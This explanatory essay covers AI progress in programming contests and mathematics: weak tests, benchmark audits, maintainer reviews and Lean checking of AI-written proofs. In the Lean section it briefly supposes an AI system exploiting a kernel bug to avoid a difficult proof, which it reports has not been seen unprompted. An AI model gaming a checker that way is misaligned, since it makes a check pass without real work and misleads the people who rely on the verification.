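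The obvious method, trying every combination of letters and Backspaces, always gives the right answer but is too slow for the time limit, because 30 letters already allow about a billion combinations. Contestants have to find a faster method, which is easier to get wrong.

### From AlphaCode to the 2026 contests

The table shows how AI systems have improved in three kinds of contest. Codeforces is a website that holds weekly contests and rates its users on a scale similar to Elo. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students and gives partial credit. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. AtCoder, a Japanese site, invites the world's best contestants to its finals.

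| Year | System | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaCode | Codeforces, simulated | Top 54.3% on average, rating 1,238 |
| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces | 85th percentile |
| 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Codeforces, simulated | 89th percentile, rating 1,673 |
| 2024 | OpenAI o1-ioi | IOI | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile |
| 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Codeforces, simulated | 99.8th percentile, rating 2,724 |
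| 2025 | OpenAI system | AtCoder heuristics final | Second, behind one person |
| 2025 | OpenAI system | IOI | Behind only 5 of 330 people |
| 2025 | OpenAI system | ICPC final | 12 of 12 problems |
| 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder algorithm final | First, 8,300 points to 4,300 |
| 2026 | Nemotron system | IOI | 535.4 points; best person 498.27 |

In 2024 OpenAI's o1-ioi could write good programs but could not identify them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, while the rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 at random would have earned about 156 points. A human-designed selection method that compared the candidates' behaviour on test inputs increased the score to 213. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the same system scored 362,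 just above the gold-medal threshold.

The next model, o3, learned to check its own programs, often by writing a second one that was slow but simple, running both on small inputs and comparing their outputs. On the same IOI problems, it scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions, without the hand-designed selection method.

At the 2025 AtCoder heuristics final, a programmer known as Psyho overtook OpenAI's system during a ten-hour contest. The problems there have no known best answer, and the judge scores how good each solution is. At the ICPC final that September, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems, including one that no human team solved. It had the same five hours as the students, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported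 that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for second place among the university teams.

The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final was a harder test. Two hours in, OpenAI's system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and no person had solved more than one problem. The system solved one of the two after about three hours and the other before the end. No person solved two of the five problems (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*). At the IOI that August, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models beat the best human score under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

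AI systems matched the best university teams in September 2025 and the best individual contestants by mid-2026. These dates apply only to problems with a definite right answer, since a person won the heuristics final in 2025. AI systems and people had equal time and submissions, but the effort was not equal, because no person could write 10,000 programs in an afternoon.

### Wrong programs that pass every test

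A judge can accept a wrong program if none of the test inputs exposes the error. Suppose a program for Backspace prints YES whenever s ends with t. The first four rows below are the problem's published examples.

| s | t | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES | YES |
| abc | a | YES | NO |

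When s ends with t, the typist can always succeed by pressing Backspace in place of every earlier letter, while the screen is still empty. But there are other ways to succeed. In the last row, the typist types *a* and *b*, then presses Backspace in place of *c*, which deletes the *b*. The program would pass a test suite containing only the four published examples.

Li and colleagues measured how often such false positives occur in problem collections that researchers use to test AI systems. For each collection, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem. CodeContests is their own collection, shown before and after they improved its tests.

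| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, before | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The researchers made new tests by slightly altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping letters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few useful tests. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%.

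The new tests did much less to catch slow programs. Codeforces does not display long test cases in full, so the collection probably lacked the large inputs that expose slowness, and small changes to short inputs would not produce them. None of this affected AlphaCode's ranking on Codeforces, because the site uses its complete hidden tests.

Weak tests are a bigger problem with AI systems than with people because AI systems can make many more attempts. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem. If one wrong program in 10,000 passes a test suite by luck, a million wrong programs will include about 100 that pass. If the system also generates fewer than about 100 correct ones, most of the programs that pass will be wrong. Contests limit this problem by capping or penalising submissions, but developers who use tests to train or select models may run the tests millions of times.

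### Tests taken from working software

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, uses 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it. Hidden tests check whether the model's fix works and whether the rest of the program still does. The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject a correct fix that works differently.

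OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the task did not require. One test needed a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed.
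- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. In one case they covered three separate faults, while the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

Those 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. When OpenAI selected the 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, three engineers independently reviewed each candidate, but this screening also missed the flaws.

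Some models solved problems whose tests should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the option the tests required. The model had evidently seen information about the real fix during training, so passing the test was poor evidence of skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers picked this as the main flaw in 9.4%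 of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed weak tests in the rest.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to include, can reject a repair that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

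The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier or at least before the study, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure to adjust for inconsistent reviewing:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Many rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or did not fix the original fault. Those changes are false positives, like the wrong Backspace program.

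METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models are much stronger.

The 68% figure also measures how consistently experts judge code. Experts reviewing a change that their own project had accepted disagreed with that decision about a third of the time. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%. Some of the disagreement was over small points, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. The figure doesn't measure how accurate the reviewers were. To measure that, researchers would have to plant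 known errors in AI-written code and count how many the reviewers found.

Evidence about speed is less direct. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes that slowdown a little less surprising. A developer who receives a nearly acceptable change still has to find what is wrong with it.

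### FrontierCode: writing down what maintainers want

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to turn maintainers' judgment into checks that a computer can run. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the developers listed blockers, which are faults that would make them refuse a change, and less serious points of quality. A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

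Ordinary tests check whether the program behaves correctly. Other checks limit which files the model may alter. The grading system also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code cannot detect the fault. A language model grades style and readability against the maintainers' written criteria. Before a task is used, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution accepted, then writes a correct but unusual solution to see whether the checks reject it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than with SWE-Bench Pro.

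In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code with a flaw that the maintainer counted as a blocker, although no test of the program's current output could detect it. The task asked for a new function to print all of the program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the right text, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines will still go to the old output.

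Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some require the model to notice things the instructions leave out, such as the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition gives no score for human programmers on the same tasks, so these figures don't show how far the models are from expert level.

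The work also exposed problems in code that people had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted. Not every difference corrects an error, but Cognition says its reviews frequently found subtle cases that the original solutions handled badly. In one project, an AI agent found a security flaw in the accepted code. After a person reviewed the flaw, Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Such careful checking is practical for a benchmark, but few projects could spend 40 hours preparing to judge each change.

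### Which ends programming has reached

Contests were already replacing unaided judgment with hidden tests before AI systems entered. In 2022, when AlphaCode was an average contestant, Li and colleagues could still find wrong programs by examining them. The 2026 contests did not test whether experts could do the same for solutions to problems no finalist had solved, so contests provide no date for the end of unaided judgment.

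It is also hard to say when human help stops being useful, because these contests did not include teams of a person and an AI system. People have continued to help by designing the procedures that systems follow. o3 did well without the selection method built for its predecessor, but Ginsburg found that a new procedure that repeatedly tests and revises programs raised a small Nemotron model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 291 to 468.

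People can probably still understand AI solutions to contest problems, partly because whoever sets a problem has to supply the right output for each hidden input, usually by writing a correct program first. If an AI system found a method that the organisers had not thought of and could not easily follow, they could still compare its answers with those of a slow, simple program on small inputs, as o3 does with its own work.

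There is no single date at which AI matches experts at writing working software. AI systems do best when the task is specified exactly. In MirrorCode, a benchmark described in a podcast by Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Models have rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, guesses that this would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. Comparing outputs can show that the new program behaves like the original on the inputs tested, but not whether people can maintain it.

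When the task is less exact, people can still help by explaining what they want and noticing what a change will make harder later. They already judged single changes inconsistently before AI had clearly matched human programmers, much as professionals did with single poker hands. But METR's maintainers could still give reasons for rejecting AI-written changes, so people could still understand repairs of that size. The human versions of those repairs changed about 17 lines on average.

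## Mathematics judged by human readers, from contests to open problems

Mathematicians check a written proof by reading it, since there are no hidden tests to run as there are in a programming contest. A computer can check a proof if someone rewrites it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, but few papers come in that form. Human readers therefore did most of the judging as AI systems moved from school contests to famous open problems.

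### Marking the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students, who write their proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each proof earns up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28, one point short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers. Gowers holds a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, and Myers chaired the committee that chose the problems. Unlike the students, the programs had the problems translated into formal language for them by people, and they took up to three days on a problem. By early 2025 AlphaGeometry 2 had reached the level of gold medallists in geometry, according to the digest *AI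 for Mathematics*.

In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five Olympiad problems, reading them in ordinary English and keeping to the students' time limit. Each scored 35, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's and had to agree on every score. Five students did better, with full marks. In July 2026 AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores. AI therefore matched the best contestants at some point between July 2025 and July 2026.

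The markers had an easier job than most judges of AI output. The problems had known solutions, the proofs ran to a few pages, and the markers were much better mathematicians than the contestants. A Fields medallist marking a silver-medal script is still far stronger than the system that wrote it. The window for research mathematicians could open only when AI could prove things that nobody had proved before, as they do.

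### From contest problems to open ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Catching the mistake took knowledge of the literature, which a reader could not get from checking the proofs line by line. Around the same time van Doorn, a mathematician who works on Erdős's problems, thought he was still better at mathematics than AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

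First Proof, a test from February 2026, was designed so that a model could not simply look up the answers. According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, eleven mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, without publishing the solutions, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. OpenAI tried all ten. It first believed that six of its proofs were probably right, then changed its mind about one after the First Proof mathematicians, who already knew how to solve the problems, published their comments. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

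Nobody had a solution to compare with when, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A 10 by 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 100 points and 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Erdős knew of arrangements that do better, but he conjectured that the number of pairs can't grow much faster than n. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, it should stay below

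n^(1 + δ)

once n is large enough. To disprove this, it is enough to find one value of δ and a supply of ever-larger arrangements that exceed the limit. A reader then has to check that those arrangements exist and count their pairs, but doesn't have to consider any others. By August the result had already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so some specialists had probably understood it within about ten weeks.

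The ten new results that OpenAI published that August each came with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone who trusts the computer's check needs to read only the formal statements of what the model proved instead of the 249 pages of argument.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports.

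September 2026 is therefore a reasonable date for parity with research mathematicians in proving theorems, though not in choosing which questions to ask. That is about a year after AI won gold at the Olympiad. The date is less exact than one from a contest because open problems are ones that people have failed to solve, so a model's success on them doesn't show how it compares with people on problems that people do solve.

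### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. The table combines figures from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and OpenAI's notice of corrections.

| Problems and manuscripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 |
| Reported as fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
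| Reported as solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 7 October | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised within days | 14 |

The share with Lean proofs looks much smaller if one counts manuscripts instead of problems. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures are compatible because many problems have several manuscripts.

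About a fifth of the 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. The formal statement of the new result in Lean takes nine lines.

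A single sign error led to all three withdrawals by breaking an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The 14 revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated reference (金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026).

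The three withdrawals out of 722, or 0.4%, reflect only errors that someone had already found, so the actual error rate may be higher. If readers had carefully checked 50 manuscripts by then, three bad ones would be 6% of those. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning, in its notes on the collection, that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

A later test suggests that real mistakes were common in OpenAI's papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer called OSVERIFY, which worked without a proof checker and reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. According to the paper, human experts might need substantial effort to find these mistakes. The preprints were not a random sample, since each claimed to solve a central problem. A mistake in a proof also doesn't make the theorem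 false. Published human mathematics contains mistakes too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalised a famous classification theorem.

Checking continued slowly after the first week. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted, five weeks after the release, that many of the results still had not gone through the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs. However, outside researchers have re-proved the release's faster method of multiplying matrices, according to Andreas Maier's November 2026 article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

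### What five experts checked in the Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired a five-member committee to review the proof. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

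The proof was already written in Lean, so the committee did not have to confirm each step. On 3 November its members were checking whether the definitions and statements in the code had their usual meanings in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the informal account (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They had finished with this first submission by 25 November.

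They found two faults. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so a different theory could also have satisfied it. The committee wrote stronger conditions, and the proof satisfied them. OpenAI had also not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. The computer had verified every step of the proof, but it could not have detected either fault.

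The committee had caused a good deal of controversy by keeping the material private during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because readers can then get a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. But they accept that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. Until physicists have discussed the matter openly, the committee will immediately publish whatever it receives, marked as unassessed and with any known problems attached.

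### A human proof that AI models read

On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that offered a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, but he brought the date forward on the day an Anthropic mathematician released an AI-assisted proof of the same hypothesis.

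About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used different AI models to find problems in Masullo's draft and had reported them. No person could have read the draft nearly that fast, since covering 940 pages in eight hours means reading almost two pages a minute.

Conrad had not necessarily missed those problems. He may have known about some of them, or not yet have reached the pages where they occur. He was also reading a draft that its author could still repair, and a mathematician doing that tries to understand the approach as well as find errors. Still, the case resembles the search for KataGo's weakness at Go, where a machine found the flaw and people could then recognise it. A specialist may be able to confirm an error in an afternoon once a model points to the page and explains what is wrong, but still has 940 pages to read if no model finds a problem.

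### Whether the aim is a verdict or understanding

By mid-September almost 5,000 mathematicians, including 25 Fields medallists, had signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its main argument, quoted in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The signatories warn that if AI companies produce verdicts of true or false ever faster, they could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

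The argument depends on how mathematicians have usually made progress. Known methods typically all fail on a famous problem, so whoever solves it has to invent a new one, and the solution is evidence that the new method is useful. Goedecke, a software engineer, agrees that AI could instead solve problems "the hard way", through long arguments with no new idea that people can reuse, but he doubts that anyone knows whether AI proofs are like that. He also expects a proof that nobody understands to help mathematicians look for a better one, because they will no longer worry that the theorem might be false.

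The October results give him some support. The 199-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release cite it. Within two days, the number theorist Frank Calegari published a short account of it for other mathematicians. One paper is not enough to settle the question, and the declaration's fears would still come true if a lab released only dull but correct proofs.

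OpenAI answered the criticism partly with money and partly with a refusal. After the declaration, it approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They set up an independent group of nine instead, and Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that they take no payment from AI companies. More than 600 people replied to the group's request for advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to do the following when they release results:

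- formalise proofs where possible, and state clearly which ones they have not formalised
- report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- rewrite proofs in the normal style of a mathematical paper and credit earlier work
- pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it

It also asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI results, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of those results. But it said it would keep testing its internal models, which it considers necessary for developing research tools. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that this ignored the central premise of the group's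 advice.

In December, the computer scientist Mark Braverman responded to his colleagues' pessimism. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people have always decided how important a theorem is, but mathematicians could avoid discussing those decisions while difficulty served as a measure of worth. He thinks mathematicians should change what they reward now that proofs are easy to produce, just as appraisers would reasonably lower the value of gold if someone invented alchemy. He also makes a practical case for continuing to train people in mathematics, because nobody can govern a world of machine reasoning if everyone defers blindly to its output.

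### Too much to read, and too hard to follow

Human readers can fall behind because there is too much to read, even if they could follow every page. Mathematics had this problem before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which Axiom Math found 96 errors, fills tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof about sums of three primes that grew to more than 500 pages. A computer completed the first full check of it in November 2026.

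AI has made this much worse by producing proofs quickly. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of computing each, measured as ChatGPT Pro use, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results, not counting failures. In the release, 560 manuscripts had no Lean proof. If a specialist needs two weeks to read one carefully, reading them all would take one person more than 21 years, or 100 people about 11 weeks. More readers would therefore solve the problem, if enough of them know the right field and are willing to do the reading.

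A proof takes more reading to check when it depends on other new papers. A 62-page paper in the release settles whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other results from the same release, so a reader has to check all three to verify the theorem. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

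More readers do not help if a proof is too hard for any of them to follow. AGMAI has different rules for papers that somebody fully understands and papers that nobody understands yet. Some of the difficulty is only bad writing. The group complains that wordy reasoning and odd terminology can make AI proofs virtually incomprehensible, which a model can often fix by rewriting them. Other proofs may stay obscure even when written clearly, because they combine more techniques than any one person knows. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The first was a proof that people could read, the second was readable but incomplete, and the last, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, existed only as computer code.

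By early December 2026, three months after parity, experts could still judge some individual results, as the Yang–Mills committee did when it noticed that a theorem was too weak. They had already fallen behind on the number of results in October, about one month after parity. People could probably also still help AI systems. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but the Riemann proof took months, with an expert repeatedly guiding the model. Nobody has run the same model on that problem without the expert, so it is hard to say how much the guidance helped.

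## Mathematics checked by computer: a proof no person has read

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He published only the Lean code, because a written version had passed 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. By the next day, specialists were fully confident that the theorem was proved, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

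### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. For example, if the list contains A and "A implies B", the next line can be B. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish proofs in this strict form. Ordinary papers leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer.

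Lean's logic is richer than Hilbert's, but its steps are just as small. For example, Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Using the second rule twice and the first rule once gives

2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 = 4

A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every step of this kind. People and AI systems usually write short commands that search for a proof, rather than the steps themselves, and Lean expands the result into steps for the kernel. If a command has a bug, the kernel should reject what it produces, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

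What the proof establishes depends on its statement, which is the theorem written in Lean, and its axioms, which are the assumptions it may use. Lean has three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. A programmer who has not finished a proof can put the word "sorry" in its place, as *The Math Is Haunted* illustrates with the theorem that 2 equals 2. The file still compiles, but asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms reveals the gap.

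### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to test an AI-written Lean proof in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He posed four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
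4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

For the Riemann proof, people had largely answered the first question in advance. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Experts had examined that statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

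Compiling such a large project can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof is larger, with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of it without errors on the day of its release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of other people reported the same result.

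The third question matters because a project could change the definitions. For example, it could define its own "zeta function" that always equals 1. That function has no zeros, so any claim about where its zeros lie would be trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

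The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people found few serious bugs in its kernel for many years, until AI models became very good at finding them (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof, but Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

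That precaution would not help if the logic that all the checkers follow had a flaw. Breitner had just finished a checker, con-leche, that has been formally proved never to accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. An independent checker called nanoda took 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Two older programs could not process one of the definitions and produced no result. No checker found an invalid step.

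*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein compiled the code, listed its axioms, replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. All four checks finished without errors on 21 November, and the proof used only the three standard axioms.

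That day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed all of Buzzard's tests. One slow check, the run of Lean's official kernel on the full exported proof, may still have been unfinished. The joint announcement lists the kernel among the programs that had accepted the full proof, but Maier reports that the run had not produced a result by the morning of 22 November. The full run mattered little because the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

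### The twenty lines people had to read

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is equivalent to:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. The real theorem is about positive integers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, even though the line compiles and looks right.

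Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof of it can compile. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the line by adding the condition x < 0 instead of x > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The Yang–Mills committee found a subtler fault of this kind when it noticed that OpenAI's first formal theorem was too weak.

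For the Riemann proof, a person has to read about twenty lines. *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, goes through them clause by clause. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis covers every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, apart from two exceptions, and asserts that the real part of s is 1/2. The first exception is the negative even numbers (−2, −4 and so on), where the zeta function is zero, so the statement would be false without it.

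The second exception is s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version did not exclude this point, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the risk. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Because the value is not 0, excluding the point makes no difference.

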